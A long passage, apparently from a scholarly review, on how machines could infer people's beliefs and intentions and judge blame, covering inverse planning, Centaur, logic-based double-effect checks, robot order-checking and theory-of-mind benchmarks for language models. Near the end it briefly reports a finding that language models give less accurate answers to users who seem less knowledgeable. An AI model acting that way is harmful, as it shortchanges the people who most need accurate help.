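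In the model, the student notices whatever is in his line of sight, updates his beliefs accordingly and, given those beliefs, walks efficiently towards what he wants. In the first experiment, 16 people rated his desires and initial beliefs. In the second, 176 people watched someone search for food carts that were hidden from the participants, and judged where the carts were. Baker and colleagues also tested simpler models. The table gives each model's correlation with people's average judgements.

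| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Location of the carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| The person already knows where everything is | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Movement cues only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The model that ignores the effort of walking fails on beliefs because a detour is informative only if it takes effort. Movement cues predicted belief judgements as well as the full model did, but only after Baker and colleagues fitted five weights to the participants' belief ratings. The same approach did much worse on desires and on the carts.

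The figures cover 73 of the 78 scenarios in the first experiment. Baker and colleagues excluded the other five because the student's path made no sense for a rational person, so the results don't show how people interpret irrational behaviour. More importantly, all of these correlations are with the participants' judgements, and there was no real student whose order could have proved them wrong.

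Baker and colleagues think such inferences are probably accurate when someone is walking towards food, since people are good at planning that. But they warn that people may assume others are rational when they aren't. The nurse who steals opioids but is desperate to stop is an example.

### What norms and character add

Bayes' rule requires a starting probability for each goal, and norms can supply it. In Robohub's *Teaching robots to behave ethically* (2015), Malle asks why human behaviour seems fairly predictable to other humans when it might look highly unpredictable to a robot. He answers that people assume others have mental states that guide their choices, and that they also know the norms that constrain those choices. He concludes that a robot with the same assumptions and norms would be much better at predicting people.

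Malle offers no experiment to support this, but the example of the nurse shows how it could work. Suppose that under the ward's rules, nurses go to the drug cabinet at eight o'clock and porters handle the linen. An observer who knows the rules is already 90 percent sure that the nurse is going to the cabinet. This time she turns right, which is the shorter way to the linen cupboard, though she may just be stopping to speak to someone. An observer who doesn't know the rules will now put the chance that she is going to the cabinet at only 23 percent, while one who knows them will put it at 73 percent.

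An observer can also use norms to predict behaviour without knowing anything about a particular person's mind. A nurse on her first day will probably wash her hands before she touches a wound, whatever else she wants. A program that learned this only as a statistical pattern would treat the norm like any other habit. Malle suggests that robots could learn to tell norms from habits as children do, by noticing how strongly people respond when someone departs from a pattern. He adds that robots can't learn some norms just by watching. If nobody on the ward ever photographs patients, a robot can't tell whether the staff forbid it or have never thought of it, so someone has to tell it.

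What people know about someone's moral character also affects their predictions. In 2005 Mauricio Delgado, Robert Frank and Elizabeth Phelps asked participants to play a game in which they could keep some money or entrust it to a partner, who might share the profit or keep it all. Participants first read life stories that presented one partner as good, one as bad and one as neutral. All three shared equally often, but participants continued to trust the good partner more. This may be because they learned less from what the good and bad partners did than from what the neutral partner did. In brain scans, a region that usually responds differently to good and bad outcomes did so clearly only when participants played with the neutral partner.

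A reputation is useful when an observer has little other evidence, but the participants still relied on it after they had better evidence. A care robot should probably use a nurse's reputation to set a starting probability, then give the reputation less weight as it sees more of her work.

### What ascriptions of intention are for

People seem to ascribe intentions in order to predict behaviour. *Blaming Mindreaders* contrasts this view with an evaluative one, on which people ascribe them mainly to judge others morally. The story of the chairman supports the evaluative view. He has the same aims and expectations whether his program harms or helps the environment, so observers who cared only about predicting him would have no obvious reason to call the harm intentional but not the help. Defenders of the prediction view can reply, as Uttich and Lombrozo do, that breaking a norm reveals more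 about a person than following one.

*Blaming Mindreaders* tries to combine the two views. It proposes that people hold others responsible using a system that recognises desires and develops early in childhood, and ascribe intentional action using a system that models beliefs and develops later. This fits the finding that children understand desire before false belief. But it does not easily explain why a nurse's colleagues blame her for misreading a label. She has no bad desire, and they blame her for failing to check what she believed.

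The philosophers Victoria McGeer and Tadeusz Zawidzki have proposed a third purpose, which is to regulate behaviour. On McGeer's view, people learn folk psychology somewhat as they learn chess. Someone who learns the rules of chess can understand other players' moves, and also starts to make moves that they can understand. Similarly, a child learns that if she says she will do something, she should either do it or have an excuse. Others hold her to this, and she becomes easier to predict because she tries to live up to what they ascribe to her.

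Zawidzki argues that almost any behaviour is compatible with countless combinations of beliefs and desires, so people could hardly predict one another if they weren't already similar. They become similar by imitating and teaching one another and by enforcing norms, processes he calls "mindshaping".

Suppose a nurse tells a patient she intends to be back at nine with his tablets. He now expects her at nine, and she knows he will complain if she doesn't come. His prediction is likely to be correct, partly because she knows he has made it.

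There is some evidence that people live up to what others say about them. In 1975 Richard Miller, Philip Brickman and Diana Bolen reported an experiment in which adults repeatedly told one class of schoolchildren that they were tidy and another that they ought to be tidy. The first class littered less afterwards. The experiment was about a trait rather than an intention, but it shows the kind of effect the regulative view predicts.

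Regulation can't explain all prediction. The student looking for lunch has made no promise, and a one-year-old who expects a circle on a screen to take the shortest path can't be holding it to one. But people probably use ascriptions of intention for all three purposes, and regulation adds requirements for a machine. A robot that tells a nurse she meant to skip a check may change what she does next, for better or worse. The staff will also want to regulate the robot. If it says it will be back at nine, it should either come back then or explain why it couldn't.

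### Simulation by an unlike mind

The third premise of the case for giving machines a folk theory is that people's ascriptions come from such a theory. One rival explanation is that people simulate others, using their own minds as a model. In their 2009 work on inverse planning, Baker and colleagues suggested that people infer others' goals with the same mental processes they use to plan their own actions. This account shows how closely the two explanations can be connected, because it resembles simulation but still requires the observer to represent what the other person wants and what her surroundings allow.

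Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, recommends that a machine with no evidence about someone start by simulation, using its own thinking process as a model of that person's, and update the model as it gains experience. He supports this with research on how children come to understand other people. However, children's minds resemble the minds they are trying to understand, so this research may not apply to a robot whose mind works differently.

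Suppose a care robot can't climb stairs and never gets tired. If it imagined itself in a nurse's place, it would predict that she will wait ten minutes for the lift to go up one floor, and that she will be as careful at five in the morning as at the start of her shift. To correct these mistakes, it would have to represent how she differs from it in what she can do and how easily she tires, and that would be at least part of a theory. A large language model may have a better starting point because it has learned from human writing, but its designers would still have to check its predictions against what people do.

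### Learning to predict people from data

The other rival approach is to learn directly from records of what people do. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, built a program called Centaur to predict what people will choose in psychological experiments. They started with Llama 3.1 70B, a language model made by Meta, and trained it further on Psych-101, their collection of about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 participants in 160 experiments, all transcribed into ordinary language. This added only 0.15 percent to the model's parameters. During training, they scored the program only on how well it predicted participants' responses, not on how well it predicted the instructions.

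Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on participants whose choices they had left out of its training. Their scores imply that Centaur gave the options these participants chose an average probability (geometric mean) of about 64 percent, compared with about 57 percent for specialised models from cognitive science and 56 percent for Llama without the extra training. Centaur did better than the specialised models in all but one experiment.

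Centaur also made good predictions about experiments that were not in Psych-101. One replaced a familiar story about spaceships with one about magic carpets, and another added a third option to a task that normally has two. Centaur still beat the specialised models on both. It also beat Llama on logical reasoning problems, which Binz and colleagues had deliberately kept out of the training data, and it predicted moral decisions well.

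This is impressive, but the specialised models that Binz and colleagues name describe how people learn, categorise and choose between gambles. Their results don't show whether Centaur would predict people's judgements of the hungry student better than inverse planning does. Centaur isn't free of folk theory either, since Llama learned from a huge amount of text in which people explain one another by what they want and believe.

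Several researchers doubt that Centaur understands the experiments. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) removed the instructions from the four tasks on which Centaur had done best. It still predicted choices better than the specialised models on all four, and on two of them it did so even when given only the sequence of choices. Liu and Ding conclude that it relies on superficial patterns, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate responses.

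They also gave Centaur a misleading instruction, always to choose "J". A program that followed it would have predicted the real choices badly, but Centaur again outperformed the specialised models. This test is less convincing than the others because the text still described participants' choices on earlier trials. A sensible observer would have seen that the participants weren't following the instruction and would have ignored it too. Liu and Ding also report that Centaur did best with the original instructions, so it does use some of the information in them.

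Predicting someone's next choice is also easier than imitating a whole session, because the program sees each real choice before it predicts the next one. Binz and colleagues let Centaur respond to its own earlier choices in three tasks and found that it behaved much as people do. In one task, it averaged 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people. But *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025), which also examined three tasks, found that the behaviour Centaur generates differs systematically from human data. Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differ considerably from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*.

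*Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour but not cognition, however well it predicts, because it specifies no mechanisms and could probably be fitted to any data with some regularity. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), one of whom also worked on Centaur, reply to a broader form of this criticism in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*. They say that critics who dismiss language models as "just" predictors of the next word should identify which capacity is missing and show that the models lack it.

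Researchers were still divided in 2026. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) proposes using programs such as Centaur to simulate participants in planned experiments. It says the data these programs produce are often hard to tell from human data, but it requires continual checks against new human data. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions the inference that a program shares the mechanisms behind human behaviour because it predicts that behaviour. Someone who only wants good forecasts can ignore that question as long as the program keeps passing the checks.

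### Predicting an error and blaming someone for it

A good forecast is not enough to decide whom to blame. Suppose a program correctly predicts that each of three nurses has a 5 percent chance of giving a wrong dose next week. The first nurse's eyesight is getting worse, and she has no way of knowing it yet. The second doesn't bother to read the labels. The third is trying to harm a patient and is waiting for an opportunity. Hardly anyone would blame the three nurses equally, even though their predicted risk is the same.

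We also can't tell from the number what would happen if the ward changed something. Larger print on the labels would help the first nurse but make little difference to the second and none to the third. A program trained on records from many wards might learn this if some of those wards had changed their labels. Without such records, it would need to represent why each nurse makes the error. Cuzzolin thinks this is the main reason for a machine to have a theory of mind, because programs that only recognise patterns can't explain the reasoning behind the behaviour they predict.

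Engineers could instead train a program on people's verdicts to predict whom they would blame. It would probably learn that they blame the careless nurse more than the one with failing eyesight. It might also learn to blame rape victims and political opponents, as some people do. If the careless nurse asked why she deserved blame, a forecast that her colleagues will blame her would not be enough of an answer. She could reasonably ask what she should have noticed and whether she had time to notice it.

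To answer those questions correctly in new cases, a program would have to keep track of what she knew, intended and could have prevented, even if no programmer had written those concepts into it. Good predictions alone don't show that a program keeps track of these things, since some language models identify a person's belief correctly and then mispredict what that person will do.

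## Systems with the concepts built in by hand

Programmers can make sure that a program keeps track of what a nurse knew and intended by writing the concepts of knowledge and intention into it. Researchers were building such systems long before large language models. Anyone can read what a hand-built system contains and follow how it reached a verdict, but someone has to write all of its contents first.

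For the care robot, the designer would have to write down the ward's norms and when they apply, a model of what each person believes and wants, and rules that lead from these to a verdict and an explanation. Each norm needs a setting, because nurses should check a patient's chart before a routine dose but not before resuscitating someone. A norm may also need a measure of how well the robot knows it. In 2017 Vasanth Sarathy, Matthias Scheutz and Bertram Malle proposed attaching a range of numbers to each norm, which narrows as evidence comes in. A robot that has seen hundreds of nurses check charts might store 0.90 to 0.95 for that norm, and 0.1 to 0.9 for a ban on photographing patients that nobody has ever mentioned.

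The robot has to keep its model of each person separate from its own beliefs, so that it can record both where a drug is and where the nurse thinks it is. Its rules for verdicts could follow the path model of blame, and it could then explain a verdict by listing the answers that led to it.

### Simulating Sue

A person has too many beliefs to write them all out, including many that nobody has ever asked her about. Bello, Bignoli and Cassimatis avoid most of this work in *Attention and Association Explain the Emergence of Reasoning About False Beliefs* (2007) by letting their program start from its own beliefs. They built it in Polyscheme, a system that combines several kinds of reasoning by applying them all to the same question.

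In their version of the false-belief task, Sue sees a cookie in jar A and goes outside. While she is away, the cookie moves to jar B. The program works out what she thinks in four steps:

1. It detects that Sue is an agent.
2. It creates an imaginary world in which it is Sue.
3. It copies its own beliefs into that world but weakens them slightly, so that they don't immediately contradict what it infers about her.
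4. It applies a few general rules inside that world.

There are five rules. An agent who can see an object knows where it is. An object can't be in two places at once. An object will probably stay where it is. An agent who can see an object will probably go on seeing it. An agent who wants an object will reach for it where she knows it is. Sue last saw the cookie in jar A, so in the imaginary world it is still there, and she will reach for it there.

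Bello and colleagues argue that three-year-olds already have all five rules but fail the task because they haven't yet learned to shift their attention to what Sue could see, so they answer from what they can see themselves. This account falls between the theory and simulation accounts of mind-reading. Its rules about seeing explain how a child who imagines being Sue "forgets" that the cookie has moved, which pure simulation can't explain. The copying explains how people ascribe so many beliefs to strangers, which a pure theory would struggle to explain.

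The copying can also go wrong. A patient who thinks morphine is poison would get the robot's pharmacology unless someone wrote an exception.

### Whether John made himself blink

Bello and Bringsjord (2013), in *On How to Build a Moral Machine*, used this model to study how people think about the self and causal responsibility. They cite Knobe and Nichols's chapter *Free Will and the Bounds of the Self*, which discusses a puzzle of this kind. Suppose John's eye blinks rapidly, either because he wants to signal to a friend or because he is startled and upset. The puzzle is whether John caused his eye to blink in each case.

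If John is his thoughts and feelings, he caused the blink in both cases, because the fright was his. But we may still be inclined to say that in the second case the fright, rather than John, caused it. Knobe and Nichols think people switch between seeing the self as the whole body, as the mind, and as an executive that stands apart from its own desires and emotions, like a president listening to advisers.

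They predict that the answer depends on how closely people look. Someone surveying a city will call a building part of Microsoft, but once she thinks about the chemistry of its bricks, it seems odd that it could be part of a corporation. Similarly, someone asking why a business venture has run short of money may trace the problem to John's anxieties and conclude that John is the problem. But if she considers one decision in detail, his anxieties look more like something he has to deal with.

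Bello and Bringsjord hypothesised that much of the variation in people's answers comes from an interaction between mind-reading and the way the mind organises knowledge. To represent this organisation, they extended the 2007 model with constraints based on psychological distance. According to the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman, people represent things more abstractly the further away those things are in time, in space, socially or in likelihood. The combination suggests an explanation of the blink. An observer at a distance represents John and his fright as one thing, whereas an observer close up simulates John and so represents the fright as part of what he faces.

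Bello and Bringsjord call their results initial. They claim that studying folk concepts this way improves our understanding of how the mind is built and gives a more systematic way to interpret such data. This is far from building a machine that makes moral judgements. A model of a single case can show that mind-reading and distance are enough to produce a pattern of answers, but a very different mechanism might produce the same pattern.

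The puzzle shows why designers can't simply ask people for their folk theory and program in the answer. In an earlier experiment, Nichols and Knobe described a universe in which earlier events completely cause everything that happens, including every decision. Only 14 percent of participants said a person there could be fully morally responsible. But when others read about Bill, who lives in that universe and burns down his house to kill his wife and children, 72 percent said he was fully responsible. A designer who programmed in the general principle would build a machine that excuses Bill, and most people would object.

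### A logic of belief, intention and obligation

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, express the concepts more strictly, in a logic called the deontic cognitive event calculus. It combines a standard logic of events and their effects with operators for states of mind and duties. For example, **B**(nurse, 8 pm, the drug is in the cabinet) means that at 8 pm the nurse believes the drug is in the cabinet. **K**, **D** and **I** work the same way for knowledge, desire and intention. The operator for obligation, **O**, has an extra place for the situation in which the duty applies.

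Ordinary logic handles states of mind badly because it lets us swap two names for the same thing. Suppose an investigator knows that the killer is whoever owns the knife. Moe owns the knife, but the investigator doesn't know that Moe is the killer. If we treat knowledge like any other relation, we can replace "whoever owns the knife" with "Moe" and prove that the investigator does know it, which is a contradiction. The same mistake would lead us to blame a nurse for knowingly giving penicillin to the man with the allergy, when she knew only that she was giving it to the patient in bed four. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's theorem prover prevents this by temporarily replacing each statement about a state of mind with a single symbol, so that the ordinary rules can't swap names within it.

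They tested the system on two trolley cases. A trolley is heading for two people. In one case the agent can switch it to a side track, where it will kill a third person. In the other, the agent can push the third person in front of it, which will stop it and kill him. Each death has a utility of −1, and the net benefit must exceed 0.5. The program checks these conditions:

| Condition | Switching the trolley | Pushing the man |
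|---|---|---|
| The act is not forbidden | Met | Met |
| The net benefit is large enough | Met: two live, one dies | Met: two live, one dies |
| The agent intends a good effect and no bad one | Met | Met |
| The bad effect is not a means to the good one | Met | Not met |

To check the last condition, the program deletes every statement that mentions the third person and runs the case again. Without him, the switched trolley still goes down the side track and the two survive, so his death was a side effect. In the pushing case, nothing stops the trolley and the two die, so the program classifies his death as a means and rejects the push. The descriptions of the two cases took 39 and 38 formulae, and the whole computation took a few seconds.

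The main strength of this approach is that every step of the reasoning can be inspected. If the hospital asked why the program had rejected the push, an engineer could point to the exact line of the proof. The proof also shows how much the designers supplied. They typed in the duty to save the two people, and the program derived the agent's intention from a rule that someone who has a duty, and believes she has it, intends to fulfil it. That rule would fail for the nurse who steals opioids, who knows she shouldn't. Researchers have modelled weakness of will in the same calculus, as *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler, 2019) mentions, but this takes separate work.

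The third condition is also easier to meet than it looks, because the program concludes that the agent doesn't intend a bad effect if it fails to prove that she does. An agent who hates the man on the side track meets the condition if nobody has written that down.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord admit that their test for a means is far from perfect. If someone hits a window with a bat, the test deletes the window along with the bat, so there is no window left to break. The test would also forbid turning the trolley in the loop case, where the man's body stops it, although a small majority of participants in Hauser's study accepted turning it. They also leave out a condition they consider part of the doctrine, that the agent would rather not be in the situation at all, because it requires hard counterfactual reasoning. The system has no probabilities, so it can't represent a lever that works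 nine times out of ten. *Strength Factors*, a paper from the same research programme, proposes an uncertainty system for such a logic.

The same checks could in principle apply to a machine that someone else built in another way, as long as it reveals its intentions and prohibitions. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord give the example of two self-driving cars that each have to hit either a person or a dog. Both hit the dog, but one has learned to like killing dogs, so only the other complies with the doctrine. Because the cars behave identically, a check based only on their actions can't distinguish them, and a check based on a car's own report of its intention works only if that report is accurate.

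### Moral grammar

In the trolley cases, someone had already worked out what caused what. The legal scholar John Mikhail tried to explain how people work this out from a story. His 2011 book *Elements of Moral Cognition* compares moral judgement to language. Speakers can tell at once that a sentence is ungrammatical, though few can state the rule, and Mikhail thinks people also judge acts by rules they can't put into words.

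On his account, the mind works like a parser, the part of a language system that turns a string of words into a tree. It puts the events of the story in chronological order, finds the causes, and marks the effects as good or bad. It then works out what the agent intended. If there is no evidence either way, it assumes she was aiming at the good effects, much as Kauppinen's charitable interpreter does. The result is a tree with the means and the end on the trunk and the side effects on branches.

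| | Trunk | Branch |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | She throws the switch → the trolley turns → the two live | The trolley hits the man, and he dies |
| Push | She pushes the man → the trolley hits him → it stops → the two live | The man dies |

The last stage applies norms to the tree. In the pushing case, the man's death is on a branch, as a side effect, because she needed only his body to stop the trolley. This troubles defenders of double effect, since the doctrine could then permit the push. Mikhail solves the problem with the legal concept of battery, harmful contact without consent. Pushing the man and having the trolley hit him are both on the trunk, so she commits battery as a means whether or not she intends his death.

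The trees describe well what a machine would need to extract from a story, but they help less with how to extract it. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call Mikhail's treatment one of the first careful ones but say it isn't formal enough to automate. A parser for "she gave him the injection" would have to know that injections break the skin, that patients usually consent to them, and that this patient might not have.

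### Too many consequences to check

A robot has to foresee the consequences of its actions as well as judge them. In the soda-can thought experiment described earlier, Briggs considers an operator who stops ordering the robot to knock down the forbidden tower and instead steers it to face the tower and says "go straight". The robot has a rule against knocking down towers but none against driving forwards, so it drives forwards and knocks the tower down.

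The designer can add a rule that going straight into a tower destroys it. But the tower might be hidden behind another one, or a neighbouring tower might topple onto it. If the robot can also throw things and repaint towers, the list of rules becomes very hard to write. This is a version of the frame problem, the difficulty of working out which consequences of an act matter without going through all the ones that don't. Dennett illustrated it with a series of imaginary robots. The first fails because it misses an obvious consequence of its action. The second considers every consequence and never acts. The third also fails to act, because it is still listing the consequences it should ignore.

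Dishonest operators make this worse, because the robot would also have to consider all the ways someone might be tricking it. Briggs points out that nobody wants a military robot to work through millions of possible misuses while an enemy attacks. He treats inferring the operator's beliefs and intentions as a separate requirement, though it could help the robot recognize when to be suspicious.

Robot designers have mostly responded by checking less. The roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed letting a human override the robot's ethical module after entering credentials, which would record who was responsible. He also proposed a "guilt" counter that goes up whenever the robot learns that it has acted unethically and makes it more cautious from then on. The robot doesn't need to identify what it did wrong. Briggs suggests a similar score for trust in the operator, which would determine how thoroughly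 the robot checks for tricks, though someone would still have to work out how to calculate it.

The robot can also question an order. When the operator says "go straight", it can reply that this would knock down the red tower. An honest operator who had forgotten the tower will apologise, while one who insists reveals something about his intentions. Briggs and Scheutz later built part of this into real robots. In a 2015 demonstration, a small robot checked each order against a short list of questions, such as whether it knew how to do the task, whether it was able to, and whether doing it would break a norm. Told to walk off the edge of a table, it refused and gave its reason. When the experimenter promised to catch it, it walked. Using a short list avoids having to work through a rapidly growing number of consequences, but this robot accepted the promise without checking it, so a liar could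 have caused it to fall and break.

Even with a complete list of consequences, the problem of how to word the norms would remain. Arvan argues in *Mental Time-Travel, Semantic Flexibility, and A.I. Ethics* that existing ways of programming ethical requirements make a machine interpret them too strictly, too flexibly or too unpredictably. For example, a robot that strictly applied a rule against causing patients pain would never allow an injection, and one that could make exceptions for any good purpose might allow almost anything.

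### Language models as readers

Hand-built theories need someone to translate the scene into their terms, and language models are good at reading ordinary prose. In *Neuro-Symbolic Models of Human Moral Judgment*, Kwon, Levine and Tenenbaum (2023) therefore use a language model to extract the morally relevant features of a story, and an explicit cognitive model to predict from those features how people will judge it. They criticise earlier attempts to align AI with human morality for using models that nobody could interpret. In a 2024 version of the paper, Kwon and colleagues add that symbolic models of moral judgement can be interpreted but can't take in natural language.

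Suppose the care robot has to assess this report: "Gave 10 mg instead of 1 mg at 3 a.m. Label smudged. Covering two bays." The language model might fill in a form based on the path model:

- Did a nurse cause the overdose? Yes.
- Was it intentional? Probably not.
- Was it her job to prevent it? Yes.
- Could she have prevented it? Not stated.

The explicit rules would then assign her moderate blame if she could have read the label and little or none if she couldn't. The robot can report both results and ask how badly the label was smudged.

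This would not work if the language model always filled in every line. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) criticises existing tests of moral competence on related grounds, arguing that a model that gives a verdict however little it knows may do well on them but fail in real situations, where the right response is often to ask for more information. Its proposed method tests the extraction step directly by asking language models to identify the morally relevant features of a scenario, weigh them and explain why each one matters.

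Other researchers have divided the work in the same way to infer mental states. In 2025 Zhining Zhang, Tianmin Shu and colleagues presented AutoToM, which automates inverse planning. A language model proposes which variables matter in a given story and estimates how likely each action would be under each hypothesis. If the answer remains too uncertain, the program adds variables or considers more of the story. This removes much of the hand-coding that limited earlier inverse planning models to scenarios involving mazes and food trucks.

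It also loses some of the advantages of hand-built systems. With a fixed form, a nurse who disputes a verdict can see that the robot put "yes" under "intentional", correct it, and rerun the rules. But she can't inspect how the language model got "yes" from the report, and a wrong entry will produce an orderly, convincing explanation of a wrong verdict. A fixed form also has no line for a consideration its designer never thought of, such as the manager having twice ignored complaints about the label printer. If the language model is allowed to add lines, the form can include this, but nobody will have checked in advance what the new lines mean or how much they should count.

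## Whether language models have and use these concepts

In tests, language models have often ascribed the right belief to someone and then failed to use it when predicting or judging what that person did. Suppose a factory mislabels a vial, and a nurse picks it up and walks to a patient's bed. A model only has to ascribe a state of mind to say whether she knows that the vial contains the wrong drug. To predict whether she will give the injection, or judge whether giving it was reasonable, the model has to use that state of mind even though the question doesn't mention it.

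### From Sally to the supermarket

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, traces the debate over theory of mind in language models to Michal Kosinski, who reported in 2023 that models such as GPT-3.5 passed classic tests without training for them. Others soon contested this. Many books and papers describe the false-belief task, so a model could have picked up the answers from its training text. In 2023 Tomer Ullman tried small changes to the stories. In one story, a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate". GPT-3.5 correctly answered that someone who had seen only the outside would expect chocolate, but it gave the same answer when Ullman made the bag transparent.

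*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tests the three abilities separately, using new stories. In one story, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model has to say whether Mary is aware of the mould, whether she will pay for the crisps or report the mould, and, given that she paid, whether that was reasonable. The stories avoid words such as "see" and "notice", which might alert a model that beliefs matter. Language models drafted 3,600 stories, and Gu and colleagues kept the 1,147 that three human annotators all approved on every point.

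They have since extended the test to newer models, up to GPT-5. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the 21 models. Guessing would produce about 50 percent.

| Model | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36.5 | 7.6 | 29.1 |
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 97.8 | 58.2 | 10.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
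| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |

The scores far below 50 percent are the most informative. A model that guessed whether Mary acted reasonably would be right about half the time. Llama 3.1 405B was right only a tenth of the time, so it must have been following a consistent but wrong method. Most likely, it read about the mould in the story and judged Mary as if she knew about it too. Someone who blamed a nurse for unknowingly using a mislabelled vial would make the same mistake.

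One of GPT-4o's answers shows how this happens. In the story, Emily has hidden a venomous snake in her toolbox, and a neighbour who has no reason to suspect this sees her carrying the toolbox towards a garden. He would probably offer to help carry it, but GPT-4o predicted that he would keep away and alert animal control. Asked to reason step by step, it gave the same answer and wrote that the neighbour would act this way "upon knowing or suspecting" that there was a snake in the box.

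Prediction isn't always harder for models than ascribing a belief. The standard false-belief task asks them to predict where Sally will look, and models had been getting that right for some time, perhaps partly because the story is so familiar. Gu and colleagues found that scores also varied a great deal between kinds of story. Predictions were nearly as accurate as belief ascriptions when the story was about health products of doubtful quality. Gu and colleagues suggest that safety training may have made models more alert to such topics. That explanation seems incomplete, since a more alert model should be more likely to expect the buyer to spot the problem.

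The word "reasonable" might also have misled the models, because buying mouldy crisps is in one sense a bad choice whatever Mary knows. But the human annotators had confirmed that each action was appropriate if the person was unaware, and this ambiguity can't explain the models' errors about what Mary will do next.

GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and companies have released stronger models since then, so we can't know from these results how the best current systems would do. But newer models haven't always done better on this test. GPT-5 and the full version of o1 (58.8 percent) both predicted behaviour less accurately than o1-preview, which came out about a year before GPT-5.

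### Whether reminders close the gap

A model might fail to predict Mary's behaviour because it can't work out what follows from her ignorance, or because it doesn't consider her ignorance. Gu and colleagues tested this by putting the model's own answer about Mary's awareness into the prompt before asking the other questions. They compared this reminder with a general instruction to think step by step.

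| Model | Task | No help | Step by step | Reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Predict | 49.5 | 62.8 | 82.8 |
| GPT-4o | Judge | 15.3 | 39.2 | 42.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Predict | 58.2 | 57.2 | 89.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Judge | 10.0 | 35.2 | 25.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Predict | 67.0 | 77.2 | 96.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Judge | 24.9 | 39.4 | 84.1 |

When reminded that the buyer didn't know, all three models predicted her behaviour fairly well. They could therefore work out what an unaware person would do, but usually failed to take her unawareness into account without the reminder. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also good at judging whether her behaviour was reasonable. Even with the reminder, the other two still mostly called the innocent purchase unreasonable.

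*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) reports a study of the same question in three small open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and GPT-oss-20B. The researchers tried reminders, worked examples in the prompt, and brief extra training on a few answered questions just before each test. Llama's prediction accuracy on *SimpleToM* rose from 28.9 percent to 37.1 percent with the training alone, 63.2 percent with a reminder alone, and 69.7 percent with both.

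The worked examples raised Llama's score for prediction to 66.0 percent but lowered its score for judgement from 26.2 to 14.0 percent. If the examples had taught Llama to keep track of what people know, both scores should have risen. It may instead have learned something about which answers tend to be correct. Saxena and colleagues point out that an improvement doesn't prove the model already had the knowledge it needed, and that a lasting failure doesn't prove it was incapable.

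They also found that the gap isn't universal. On another test, OpenToM, the three models were at most 8.5 points worse at applying mental states than at identifying them, and on a test of how mental states change over time, Qwen did better on the applied questions. Even on *SimpleToM*, scores depend on how researchers run the test. Saxena and colleagues measured Llama 3.1 8B's judgement accuracy at 26.2 percent, while Gu and colleagues had measured it at 54.6 percent. The two teams probably obtained the model's answers in different ways, and the 28-point difference is a good reason not to read much into small differences between models.

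DeepSeek-R1 and o1-preview, which generate a long chain of reasoning before answering, had the best overall scores on *SimpleToM*. But *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that such models generally did no better on theory-of-mind tasks than comparable models without this reasoning. DeepSeek-R1, for example, did not generally beat DeepSeek-V3, and making o3 and o4-mini reason for longer lowered their scores. On one test, DeepSeek-R1 and a reasoning version of Qwen3 8B improved greatly when the researchers removed the multiple-choice options. Perhaps the models had been generating arguments for the listed answers and failing to keep track of what each character knew.

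A care robot would also have to act on the beliefs it ascribes. *Agentic Large Language Models* distinguishes literal theory of mind (predicting someone's mental states or behaviour) from functional theory of mind (adapting one's own behaviour to those predictions). A robot that correctly reports that the nurse doesn't know about the vial, but lets her walk to the bed without warning her, has only the literal kind. *DialToM* (2026) lists a second benchmark, RecToM, whose results showed a similar gap between identifying mental states and predicting behaviour.

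Some evidence suggests that models respond, unprompted, to how much a user seems to know. *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment* (Street, 2024) cites a finding that language models give less accurate answers to users who appear less knowledgeable. This behavior would be undesirable in a robot that talks to patients, whatever its cause. It might involve a model of the user's mind, or it might only reproduce the way people write in different settings.

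The result about reminders is the most useful one for a designer. A robot could ask its language model what the nurse knew, then include the answer when it asks for a prediction. It should then use explicit rules to reach any verdict, since a reminder didn't reliably correct the models' own judgements.

### The chairman, asked a thousand times

A model that shares people's folk theory should also show the side-effect effect, and call foreseen harms intentional more readily than foreseen benefits.

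In an early test, Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023), in *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, gave the chairman story to text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model. They ran each version of the story 520 times and asked the model to rate, on a seven-point scale, how much blame or praise the chairman deserved. In the harm version, it chose the highest degree of blame every time, whereas only 49 percent of the people in *Many Labs 2* did. In the help version, it chose the highest degree of praise 99 percent of the time, although people give the chairman little praise.

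Park and colleagues then listed the answers in reverse order. GPT-3.5 still assigned the most blame in 94 percent of runs, but it now chose "no praise" in 96 percent. On the praise question, it had picked the last answer listed both times, so those answers plainly did not reflect the story, though its answers about blame may have. A researcher who had used only the reversed order would have concluded that GPT-3.5 blames and praises the chairman much as people do.

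### Where the asymmetry comes from

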